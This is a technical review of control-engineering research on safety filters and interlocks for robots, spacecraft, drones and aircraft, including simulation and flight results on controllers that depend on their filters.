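*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses these stops, called undesired equilibria, for general machines whose controllers would reach the goal from anywhere without a filter. The stops all lie on the boundary of the safe set. In the plane, a single bounded obstacle produces an odd number of them, and if each is either a trap or an unstable stop, there is one more unstable stop than traps. The broad ellipse fits this pattern, with a trap in the middle of its face and an unstable stop on either side. If endless loops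 are ruled out, there must be at least one stop, because some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a path that separates the two groups can pass on neither side.

Mestres and colleagues prove that making the filter more or less cautious does not remove a trap, because neither α nor the choice of margin function for a given safe set changes where the stops are. In one of their examples, every point on a line segment is a stop, whichever stabilising linear controller the designers use.

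It can help to change the controller together with the weights that determine how the filter trades off corrections in different directions. Chen and colleagues tune both at the same time as α. In each round, their algorithm simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points and adjusts the parameters so that the robot gets close to the goal quickly, while ensuring that the controller would still be stable without the filter. In a course with five elliptical obstacles and an outer boundary, the original design had three traps and one unstable stop. After tuning, only unstable stops remained, and every simulated path reached the goal. The simulated robot moved in a plane and used a linear controller, which has only a handful of gains to adjust. The stability constraint is written for those gains and has no direct equivalent for a large neural network.

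### Paths that run away or go round in circles

A machine can stay within its safe set and still move ever further from its goal. Mestres and colleagues show that for any linear machine with fewer independent commands than state variables, which includes most vehicle models, there is a safe set with a straight boundary in which the state diverges to infinity from some starting points under every controller that keeps it within the boundary. The cause is the choice of safe set, so no filter can prevent the divergence. If the machine only has to avoid an obstacle of limited size, such as a pillar, a large enough α keeps every path from a given region bounded.

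Engineers can test for runaway paths before they build anything. According to *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026), a linear machine whose filter enforces a straight boundary has such paths if its equations of motion under the filter's correction have a positive real eigenvalue, which is a rate of exponential growth. Some of these paths diverge while staying exactly on the boundary.

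A third possibility is that the machine loops forever. In the plane, a large enough α rules this out, but Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which a loop remains for every choice of α. In their example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units from the goal, and the machine would spiral into the goal if the ball were not there. With the filter active, one path circles the far side of the ball forever.

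However, a real machine would be unlikely to stay on that path. Applying the sliding argument to the example's numbers shows that the loop is unstable. A path displaced towards the middle of the circle ends in a trap on the far side of the ball, while a path displaced outwards gets around the ball and reaches the goal. The loop is the boundary between these two outcomes, and the trap is the more serious problem.

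### Quantities that the barrier leaves out

A filter that protects one quantity can destabilise another. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this with three state variables. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are like the position and speed of a cart whose acceleration is the command. The third changes at the rate

3x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Without control, a positive x₃ keeps growing, but an ordinary controller can bring all three variables to rest. The safe set consists of all states in which x₁ is not negative.

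With the settings in this example, the filter also keeps x₂ at or above −2x₁ so that x₁ does not fall too quickly. The sum 3x₁ + x₂ can then never be negative. But the controller can bring a positive x₃ down only by making that sum negative for a while, which it does by letting x₁ fall fast. The filter prevents this, so a positive x₃ at least doubles every 0.7 seconds.

In the simulation of Choi and colleagues, x₁ stayed within its limit with the filter on, but x₃ grew without bound. Without the filter, x₁ also stayed within its limit and the system settled, so the filter turned a successful recovery into a failure. They conclude that designers must not use the filter in this case. When they changed the model so that x₃ decayed by itself, the same filter did almost no harm. In general, for linear machines with a single command, boundedness is guaranteed only if the part outside the barrier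 is stable on its own.

A second actuator can solve the problem. In another simulation, the filter had to keep a pole on a moving cart within 60 degrees of upright, and the machine had a second motor at the pole's hinge. The plain filter kept the pole within this limit, but the cart drifted away. When Choi and colleagues added a stability condition for the cart to the filter's optimisation, the cart stopped drifting and the pole stayed within its limit. To use this remedy, designers must know which unprotected quantities can diverge and have a model of them. For a humanoid robot, one such quantity is balance, which is much harder to model than a cart.

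### Judging a command by its backup

A CBF that respects the limits of real actuators is hard to find, so some designers start from a manoeuvre they already trust, such as stopping. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters of this kind. One, model predictive shielding, simulates the machine following the controller for one more step and then switching to the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path is safe and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely, the filter passes the controller's command. Otherwise the backup takes over. This is the simplex rule with the safe set calculated during operation. A backup CBF instead uses the smallest margin along the simulated backup path as h, and corrects the command without switching.

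Both designs evaluate a command by the backup manoeuvre that would follow it and give little weight to what the controller would do next. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and identify it as a source of needless interventions.

An intervention can also cause a crash during a recovery. Take again the car at 20 m/s that can swerve clear of an obstacle in 0.8 seconds but cannot stop in time. If the backup manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line, one step of swerving followed by braking ends in a collision, so the check fails. Model predictive shielding then replaces the swerve with braking, and the car hits the obstacle. The safety guarantee does not cover this case, because the backup could no longer succeed when the obstacle appeared.

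The third filter, gatekeeper, tests many switching times and lets the controller continue if a later switch to the backup would be safe. For the swerving car, a switch after 0.8 seconds passes the test. Kim and colleagues prove that whenever model predictive shielding accepts a command, gatekeeper does too.

The difference was large in simulation. In one scenario, a car was driving in a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to cross a lane containing another vehicle to reach an empty one. The car could have stayed in its lane. Gatekeeper left the controller in charge all the time, compared with 67.5 per cent of the time for model predictive shielding and 60.8 per cent for the backup CBF. Both of these alternatives made an unnecessary lane change. In a corridor with a moving obstacle and a side pocket to hide in, the robot reached its goal only with gatekeeper. These figures are averages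 of five runs per scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism but are little guide to how often it matters in traffic.

Gatekeeper also relies more on prediction. Model predictive shielding requires a working backup after every step, whereas gatekeeper may let the machine pass through states where no backup would work yet. During the 0.8-second swerve, the car's safety depends on the filter having correctly predicted what the controller will do. If the controller were a network that steers from camera images, the filter would have to predict those images too.

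### When filtering costs nothing

Most of these problems arise because the controller and the filter were designed separately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller trained with the filter need not lose any performance. The proof covers standard reinforcement learning, in which the controller receives the full state and training maximises the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

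Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the machine for ever without a failure. A command is safe if the next state is certain to be in Ω. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves every safe command unchanged. Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem has these conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time.
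- Every training episode starts in Ω.
- The machine's behaviour and the reward rule do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The reward during training depends on the command after filtering.
- Training produces a controller whose total reward, with the filter active, is within some small amount ε of the best possible.
- The same filter is active in deployment.

The controller and filter together then achieve a reward within ε of that of the best controller that never fails. They can still perform worse than a controller that risks failure.

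The core of the proof is short. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward from executing command a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and φ(s, a) for the filtered command. Then

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a),

because the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe commands. Searching among all commands with the filter on is therefore the same problem as searching among the safe commands only. This is compatible with the robot stuck at (4, 0), whose controller had no training with the filter. A robot that halts there earns less than one that goes around, so training with the filter would favour going around.

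The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. A CBF filter is not, because it restricts safe commands before the machine reaches the boundary. In the wall example, it made the car brake firmly with several metres still to spare. With an overcautious filter, the same argument shows at most that training can find the best behaviour the filter permits. In the three-variable example of Choi and colleagues, even that behaviour is inadequate, because every permitted command lets a positive x₃ diverge.

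Oh and colleagues acknowledge that calculating a perfect filter exactly is impractical beyond about six state dimensions. Their tests used a simulated car with 40 or 72 sensor readings, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version accepted a command only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations. With both versions, the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. This is encouraging, but the car was safe whenever it stood still, unlike an aircraft or a walking robot in mid-stride.

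Other conditions are also hard to meet on real machines. Brakes wear and loads vary, so a machine's behaviour changes over time. A network often receives only part of the state, as the humanoid networks of Mohnot and colleagues did. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the best possible controller. It extends existing convergence proofs to the filtered setting, but those proofs require conditions, such as sufficient exploration, that engineers can rarely verify for a large network.

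The requirement to deploy the same filter is easy to break, for instance with a software update that changes a threshold. The reward depends only on the executed command, as it did for the humanoid that pushed against its filter, so a network can be optimal in the theorem's sense even if it drives straight at a wall and relies on the filter to stop the car. If the filter is then weakened or switched off, the theorem guarantees nothing about the network's behavior.

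## Simulation experiments on controllers trained with and without protection

The theorem of Oh and colleagues allows for networks that rely on their filter, but it cannot show how often training produces them. Researchers can get some idea from simulation by training the same network with and without an interlock, then testing both versions in the same scenes with the interlock on and off.

### A spacecraft that relied on its speed limiter

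Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of controllers trained with and without protection in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had tried to reproduce published claims about safe reinforcement learning and found that some papers gave only the protected networks easier starting positions or tuned settings. When they removed such differences, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

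For their own study, the researchers trained 880 networks on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions and docking it in three. They used four interlocks, two simplex designs and two safety filters. One of each kind was explicit, meaning its safe set was defined in advance, and the other was implicit, meaning it simulated a backup manoeuvre during operation. They trained each set-up with ten random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the random choices in training. They tested every trained network 100 times with the interlock on and 100 times with it off.

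The experiments also compared two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from what the current network does, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from older data and explores more. The SAC networks rarely docked under any conditions, so the useful docking evidence comes from PPO.

In the docking task, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The interlock enforces a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, so the limit at 125 metres is 0.46 m/s. In two dimensions, networks trained with the implicit simplex interlock docked in 92 per cent of runs with the interlock on and in 34 per cent with it off. On average, runs with the interlock off lasted 176 steps instead of 483, and the craft broke the speed limit in 148 of those 176. Hamilton and colleagues treat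 such a drop in performance as the sign that a network depends on the interlock.

Networks trained with the explicit filter learned to thrust towards the target and leave the speed to the filter. A craft that started 125 metres away and flew exactly at the speed limit would come within 20 metres of the target after about 310 one-second steps. The networks took 327 steps on average, and the filter corrected them in 288 of those. Relying on the filter in this way works well for docking as long as the filter works.

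However, a drop in success doesn't prove that training with the interlock caused the problem. Networks trained with neither an interlock nor a penalty also docked less often without the implicit simplex interlock, in 27 per cent of runs compared with 73 per cent with it on. With it off, they broke the speed limit in 144 steps per run, about as often as the networks that had trained with it (148). Both groups lost reward for arriving too fast, but not for speeding on the way. The interlock's effect seems to have been more to keep the networks from learning to slow down than to teach them to speed.

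The pendulum experiments give cleaner evidence of dependence on the interlock, but only for one way of training. The researchers altered one group's training records so that the interlock's commands replaced the network's own. With PPO, this group kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the interlock on, but for only 65 steps on average with it off. Networks that had never trained with an interlock lasted all 200 steps without one. PPO learns correctly only from commands that the network itself chose, so the substitution probably damaged the learning too. The PPO networks trained with the interlock and unaltered records also balanced the pendulum without it. They never triggered the interlock in the final tests, so they were not relying on it.

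### What penalties changed, and what chance may explain

To discourage dependence, Hamilton and colleagues deducted reward whenever the interlock intervened. The table gives the results for PPO networks docking in two dimensions.

| Interlock in training | Penalty | Docked, interlock on | Docked, interlock off | Speed violations per run, interlock off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
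| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit filter | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit filter | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit filter | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit filter | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

For networks trained with the two filters, the penalty raised the share of unprotected runs that docked from about a fifth to nearly four-fifths, but these networks still broke the speed limit about 150 times per run. Only the explicit simplex design with a penalty produced networks that docked and kept to the limit. With the implicit simplex design, the penalty helped little in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the penalised networks docked in 92 per cent of unprotected runs, with about one violation per run.

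The sizes of the penalties may explain this uneven pattern. The reward fell by 0.001 points for every step in which the interlock intervened, but by at least 0.1 points for every step over the speed limit. If an interlock always keeps the craft below the limit, the network never receives the larger penalty. Test scores included both penalties. In two dimensions, the unpenalised networks with the implicit simplex interlock scored about 2 points, close to the maximum, so they must have exceeded the limit rarely, if at all, while it was on. With the explicit simplex interlock the score was −22.5, which implies roughly 200 steps over the limit per run. That interlock evidently let the craft exceed the limit, so penalised training could correct the speeding through the larger penalty. This explanation is inferred from the published scores, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's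 size to future work.

Chance in training also accounts for some of the differences. Hamilton and colleagues write that the random seed determines whether a network becomes dependent. Their averages don't show how many of the ten networks in a group were dependent, because the figure is about the same whether all ten succeed a third of the time or three or four always succeed and the rest always fail. Their 880 networks include, for each interlock, a new set trained without protection or penalty. The interlock plays no part in training these networks, so differences between the sets should be due to chance. In two dimensions, the four sets docked in 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent of runs with the interlock off. A rise from 34 to 46 per cent could therefore easily be chance, while a rise from 23 to 80 probably is not.

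An interlock can also make a working controller fail. In the three-dimensional docking task, networks trained without an interlock but with a penalty for violations docked in 80 per cent of runs. With the implicit filter on, they docked in only 3 per cent, and the filter intervened at every step. Three groups of networks trained with this filter in different ways had identical average scores with it on, to the last printed digit, so their commands can hardly have affected the motion. The problem seems to be a fault in this filter more than a general hazard of interlocks. In the other seven combinations of interlock and docking task, switching the interlock on changed the success rate of networks trained with only the penalty by less than three percentage points, even where a filter corrected them more than 100 times per run.

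### Why training does not notice how unsafe a command was

Mohnot and colleagues noticed that a controller can earn the same reward whether a filter changes its action a lot or a little. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and analyze how it affects training.

Suppose a filter limits a robot to 5 m/s. Whether the network proposes 6, 9 or 20 m/s, the robot moves at 5 and the reward is the same. Training follows the slope of the expected reward, which is zero between 6 and 20, so it doesn't favour 6 over 20. With several actuators, this happens along every line that leaves the set of safe commands at a right angle to its boundary, because the filter moves all the commands on that line to the same boundary point. The network can still learn which boundary point is best, but not to bring its proposals back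 towards that point. With a simplex interlock, all rejected commands in a given state lead to the same reward, because the interlock replaces them with the same backup command.

Markgraf and colleagues show that this problem tends to get worse when the filter is made the last layer of the network, which lets training calculate how each proposal affects the corrected command. The calculated effect is exactly zero in the direction that matters. If training instead treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings, it relies on a learned estimate of future reward, and errors in that estimate may leave some slope by accident. In their tests with networks that always give the same command in the same state, several training runs with the built-in filter failed to converge. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same loss of slope and warns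 that it can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely.

The usual remedy is to deduct

w·‖d − u‖²

from the reward, where d is the network's proposal, u the corrected command and w a weight. With w at 0.1, proposing 6 m/s costs 0.1 points, 9 costs 1.6 and 20 costs 22.5, so the slope now leads back to the limit. A fixed deduction for each intervention, like the one in the docking study, charges the same for 6 as for 20. It makes unsafe commands less attractive than safe ones, but a network far outside the safe set still has no slope to follow.

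Markgraf and colleagues tested the proportional penalty on four tasks, with seven training runs for each method. With an algorithm whose networks choose commands partly at random, the penalty clearly improved performance in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor drone, and slightly improved it in managing a building's energy. It made performance slightly worse in a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. Large penalty weights could also worsen performance on the pendulum task. The penalty trains the network to avoid corrections as well as do its task. During a recovery, the best escape may run along the boundary, and a heavily penalised network might not take it.

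### Training a network to manage without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted a network that could work without its filter after training. They combined a CBF filter with a penalty that grows with the constraint violation and the filter's correction, and trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. The robot was a point that moves at the velocity the network commands. The table gives its success in 1,000 random layouts.

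| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The network trained with only the filter did worse without it than a network that had never had any protection. This is stronger evidence of dependence than the docking result, where the unprotected networks had the same weakness. The penalty was almost entirely responsible for removing the dependence, since adding the filter to it raised success by only 0.8 percentage points. The combination's advantage over the penalty alone was larger, about 4 points, when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. Yang and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied across repeated training runs, so small differences may mean little.

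Yang and colleagues conclude that the network has internalised the safety constraint. It had certainly learned a good deal, and a humanoid robot trained with their method avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. But in simulation the network failed in 7.3 per cent of layouts without the filter and in 1.0 per cent with it. Designers who can run the filter on the finished machine would lose this roughly sevenfold reduction in failures by removing it. Yang and colleagues argue, however, that noisy estimates of the robot's state make such filters hard to use on real humanoids.

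### Two tests that rank the same networks differently

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) assumes that the filter stays on. In the main experiment, a simulated Crazyflie drone follows a figure of eight for five seconds. The figure extends slightly beyond the position limits, so the drone cannot follow it perfectly while the filter is on. The filter plans 20 steps ahead and passes a command only if a safe path exists from the resulting state.

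Training with the filter differed from ordinary training in three ways. The filter corrected every command, the reward fell by a weight times the squared correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. The best possible score was 250. Each figure in the table is an average over five seeds and 100 starting states.

| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off |
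|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The network trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scores highest when the filter is on. When the filter is removed, it scores about a seventh as much as the network trained without the filter. That second network's score improves when the filter is removed, because the score measures only how close the drone stays to the figure and the filter no longer keeps the drone inside the limits.

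The difference between these two columns explains why two studies appear to contradict each other. Hamilton and colleagues define the best training method as the one whose networks perform best with the interlock off. They conclude that training without an interlock, with a penalty for violations, usually works best, and they recommend an interlock with a penalty only if training itself has to be safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues judge the network and filter together, and they recommend training with the filter.

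If a sensor fault, a software update or an operator can disable the interlock, the manufacturer needs test results both with and without it. Testing the network and interlock together shows how well the machine works in normal use, but not how well the network works alone. In the drone experiment, a penalty weight of 10 gave nearly the best score with the filter and the same average without it. The scores behind that average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Every method led to violations of the limits once the researchers removed the filter, so even the networks that kept their scores were not safe alone.

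Training with the filter only modestly improved the score with the filter on. The best result was 14 points above ordinary training, about the same as the spread within each group. Training with a simple penalty for violations and no filter reached 210.3. Training with the filter improved the smoothness of the flight more than the score. The measure of how abruptly the commands changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5 with a penalty weight of 1, which suggests that much of the chattering came from using a network trained without the filter. Violations during training also fell from 83 per cent of steps to about 0.2 per cent, which matters a great deal for training on a real machine.

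Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Crazyflie, with five flights per method and the filter on. Out of a possible 375, ordinary training scored 264, ordinary training with a penalty for violations scored 312, and training with the filter scored 316. The real flights confirm that a network does better when it is trained with either the filter or the penalty, but they give little basis for choosing between the two.

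### An interlock that fails halfway through a recovery

All these tests keep the interlock either on or off for a whole run. A real interlock may disengage just after it has intervened, and the network then has to control the machine from a state it would not have reached alone.

In the pendulum task, the limit is 1 radian from upright, or about 57 degrees. If the interlock catches the pendulum at rest at 0.9 radians and then fails, the task's equations imply that the pendulum will fall past the limit within three steps, or 0.15 seconds, unless the network commands a correcting torque. Full torque in the right direction would easily keep it within the limit. A network trained without the interlock would probably have met such states and learned what to do, but one that depends on the interlock may not have, because the interlock brought the pendulum back during training.

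In the docking task, by contrast, an unprotected craft builds up speed all the way from its starting point, so losing the interlock halfway would leave it less distance to accelerate over. A whole run with the interlock off may therefore be a harsher test than a failure partway through, and its results don't carry over directly, in either direction, to failures during a recovery.

The drone experiment changed the filter slightly between training and testing. During training, the filter minimised only its next correction, and in the tests it minimised the next two together. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that this reduced chattering for every training method. The theorem by Oh and colleagues requires the same filter to stay in use, so the change breaks its condition, but it did no apparent harm here. The change also made the filter gentler, and networks may be less tolerant of one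 that makes it intervene harder or later.

### How the simulated tasks differ from real machines

The simulated networks mostly had much better information than real ones. Hamilton and colleagues gave each network the full state of the machine without noise. The interlock also had an accurate model, since the researchers had programmed the world it was predicting. The largest error in the filter's one-step predictions was 0.02 in the drone simulation and 0.13 on the real drone, although the two set-ups ran at different rates and tracked different quantities. Because the real measurements included many outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the filter's error bound at 0.05. Some measured errors exceeded this bound, so the filter's formal guarantee did not strictly cover the real flights.

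Success rates over whole runs also mix routine operation with recovery. The docking craft starts at rest and far away, and most of its violations are ordinary speeding on a clear approach. A network could do well on average and still fail in the few runs where it and the interlock correct the same emergency. To check for this, researchers would have to count those runs separately, which is easy in simulation because they can restore any state and replay it with a different interlock.

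The interlocks in the four experiments check every command using the same state the network receives and return control as soon as a command passes, unlike most interlocks in cars and aircraft. None of the experiments included a latched interlock like the F-16's, an override like the one in a car's emergency braking, or two interlocks acting on the same machine.

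## Tests on physical robots and aircraft

A humanoid robot still has to keep its balance after a filter stops its arm halfway through a reach, and an aircraft still has to fly after a monitor switches off its neural network. Mohnot and colleagues tested a filter on a walking robot in 2026. Twenty years earlier, NASA flew a neural network under fixed-rule monitors on an F-15. The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16, since 2022.

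### Three mismatches between a filter and a network trained without it

Mohnot and colleagues studied trackers, which are networks that receive a reference motion, such as a recording of a person reaching for a shelf, and compute joint commands that make the robot follow it without falling over. They used two tracker designs, TWIST2 and SONIC, and added a CBF filter to keep the robot's body clear of obstacles. They attribute the problems that followed to mismatches in dynamics, objective and information.

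The dynamics mismatch arises because a tracker learns to balance a robot that carries out its commands, but the filter sometimes has to correct them. The filter makes some allowance for balance by selecting the correction that least disturbs the forces at the feet, the posture and the rest of the motion. But it accounts only for the present instant, so the tracker may still respond badly over the next second.

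The simulated run described earlier shows how quickly this can escalate. The robot bent forward and raised a knee after the filter corrected its torso. About a second later, the filter was also correcting the robot's hand while the robot was regaining its coordination. About two seconds after that, the robot was more upright but still out of place. In a comparison run with the same tracker and scene but no filter, the robot did not bend or raise its knee in this way. An unexpected step also makes the filter less reliable, because its model of the robot depends on which feet are carrying weight. If the model is wrong about that, the filter's corrections can disturb the robot's balance further.

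The objective mismatch arises because the tracker is rewarded for staying close to the reference even where the reference passes through an obstacle. If the filter holds the hand back, the tracking error persists and the tracker pushes forward again. On the physical robot, this caused the violent oscillations, and the robot knocked the ball out of place.

The tracker has no input describing the obstacle, which is the same information mismatch as in the thought experiment with the ball to the left or right of the hand's path. A penalty for corrections cannot correct this, because it favours avoiding the ball but gives the network no information about which direction avoids it.

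### What information, history and penalties contributed

Mohnot and colleagues proposed CoFiT (Constrained Filter-aware Tuning), a method that continues training an already trained tracker with the filter switched on. It also gives the network more information and changes its reward. They compared 29 versions in simulated scenes with spherical obstacles, training each one three times.

For the nearest constraint, the network receives the safety margin, the direction in which changing the command would increase that margin, the current clearance, and the clearance's rate of change. The filter already calculates most of this, so supplying it takes little extra computation. Giving the network only the margin or only the direction worked no better than giving it no information, but giving it both substantially reduced violations. The full set worked better than giving the network the positions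 of all obstacles, presumably because a network given only positions must infer which commands they rule out.

Adding a history of the nearest constraint also reduced the time in violation, and adding the filter's past corrections reduced it further.

Of the penalties, the one on the size of the filter's correction brought most of the benefit. A penalty on proposals that violate the safety condition before correction helped further. CoFiT also uses a third penalty because this filter may relax some constraints when no command satisfies them all. A tracker that pushes harder may then cause more relaxation without causing more correction, which a penalty on corrections alone would miss. The third penalty added little in the tests, and Mohnot and colleagues write that other designers could reasonably choose differently.

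They then trained both trackers in simulated household scenes. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which any part of the robot was in violation. The filter was always on during testing.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75 | 20.45 |
| With the filter | 19.31 | 14.20 |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48 | 13.38 |
| With the filter and added information | 5.01 | 12.40 |
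| With all of these (CoFiT) | 1.71 | 11.27 |

The order is the same for both trackers, but the sizes of the improvements are very different. For TWIST2, most of the improvement came from the added information. For SONIC, about two-thirds came from just training with the filter on, and even after CoFiT the robot was in violation more than a tenth of the time. Designers who use the method on a third tracker can therefore expect some improvement but can't predict its size from these figures.

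Greater safety also came with less accurate tracking. SONIC's average tracking error was 7.1 cm after training without the filter, 12.6 cm after training with it and 13.1 cm after CoFiT, so nearly all of the increase came with the filter. The increase is partly unavoidable because the obstacles could overlap the reference, and a robot has to leave the reference to avoid them.

### Ten reaches past a basketball

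A Unitree G1 reached past a basketball, following a reference motion that entered the forbidden region around the ball. The filter treated this region as a sphere 32 cm across, including a buffer of about 4 cm that the researchers had fixed beforehand. They compared CoFiT with a baseline, the same tracker after further training without the filter. They ran ten trials for each combination of tracker and training, all with the filter active. Operators pressed an emergency stop when the robot thrashed violently.

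| Result | TWIST2, baseline | TWIST2, CoFiT | SONIC, baseline | SONIC, CoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that needed a stop | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Time in violation | 46.85% | 8.13% | 7.64% | 5.24% |
| Average tracking error | 9.38 cm | 7.55 cm | 5.45 cm | 12.17 cm |
| Size of the filter's corrections (radians) | 1.362 | 0.449 | 0.801 | 0.750 |

With TWIST2, the improvement was large on every measure, including accuracy, because a robot that thrashes about follows its reference poorly. The baseline's time in violation also varied much more from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points, compared with 2 for CoFiT.

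SONIC, a tracker with no training on the filter, completed all ten trials without a stop, although it touched the ball lightly in the illustrated trial. Adding a filter to a finished network therefore doesn't always cause trouble. CoFiT more than doubled SONIC's tracking error. Violation time fell from 7.64 to 5.24 per cent, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation within either group, so it may be due to chance. One SONIC trial with CoFiT had unusable logs and counts only towards the number of stops. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC tracked less accurately partly because it received no information about the robot's position in the room, but they did not test this.

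The physical trials can't show which part of CoFiT made the difference, because the baseline had none of its parts. The researchers also didn't run the robot with the filter off, so the trials don't show how much of the thrashing the filter caused. The evidence on both points comes from their simulations.

Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional safety guarantee. The filter holds each command for a fiftieth of a second while the robot keeps moving, its model of the robot is inexact, and it may relax a constraint that it cannot satisfy. Each of these breaks an assumption of the usual control barrier function (CBF) proof. The researchers therefore measured how often violations occurred. On the real robot, there were violations in all four test conditions.

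### An aircraft that learned while it flew

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project developed a neural network to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The network was much simpler than a humanoid's tracker. It multiplied a handful of inputs by adjustable weights and added the result to the commands of a conventional controller. Unlike the other networks described so far, it kept learning during the flight. If the aircraft did not respond as a reference model predicted, the weights changed until the error shrank. Engineers tested the network by programming artificial failures into an F-15, such as a stabilator (a movable horizontal tail surface) frozen in one position.

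The network ran on a single computer with no backup. The worst fault engineers considered was a hardover, in which the computer suddenly drives a control surface far to one side and holds it there. The aircraft's main flight computers therefore monitored more than a dozen quantities, including acceleration, roll rate and angle of attack (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*). If any quantity left its permitted range, the main computers disengaged the network and reverted to the conventional control laws.

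In simulation, this interlock acted too late after a hardover in pitch. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, it did not act, because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

The engineers added a second interlock, called a floating limiter, that monitors the network's commands directly. It places a window around the current command, within which the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window drifts slowly towards the command, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command to the speed of the drift, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network. With this interlock, the simulated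 hardover in pitch peaked at about 2.3 g.

The signal to stop learning serves the same purpose as freezing an integral term. It also gave the F-15 a link from the interlock to the controller, which add-on protection often lacks.

A limiter of this kind has to distinguish a fault from a large corrective action, though both can look like a fast command in one direction. Larson and colleagues wanted a tight window before any failure, a wider one while the aircraft reacted to it, and another setting once the aircraft had settled. In roll, the permitted drift rose from 1 degree per second cubed at the start to as much as 850 after the largest stabilator failures. The engineers chose the settings separately for each type and size of failure, which was possible because they had also chosen the failures. After real damage, a monitor would have to identify the failure first.

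Even with these settings, the limiter was "too efficient" in a few simulated cases. It disengaged the network during the manoeuvre or within a few time steps of the network being engaged, typically in the cases with the largest failures, when the aircraft needed the most correction. The engineers overcame the problem by replacing the simulations' pre-programmed stick movements with recorded movements from human pilots, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. The limiter's success therefore depended partly on pilots reducing how much the network had to correct.

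### Disengagement and failures in flight

Reverting to the conventional controls mid-manoeuvre can jolt the aircraft, so the pilots asked that a disengagement change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports on the 2006 flights, in which pilots deliberately disengaged the system during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals. All the resulting transients were mild. The pilots flew their formation tests two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, further away than usual, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

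The network's own performance was mixed. It helped considerably when engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements of how far the strength of the pitch feedback could fall before the aircraft became unstable. For the most severe failure flown both with and without the network, this works out to a reduction of about 18 per cent without it and 44 per cent with it.

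However, the weights did not settle. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster until the aircraft can no longer keep up. No controller could remove the resulting error, but the network adjusted its weights in response anyway, much as an integral term winds up. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the weights kept changing and one reached its fixed limit. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe, and that abrupt manoeuvres after a failure or to avoid a collision may affect the network in a similar way.

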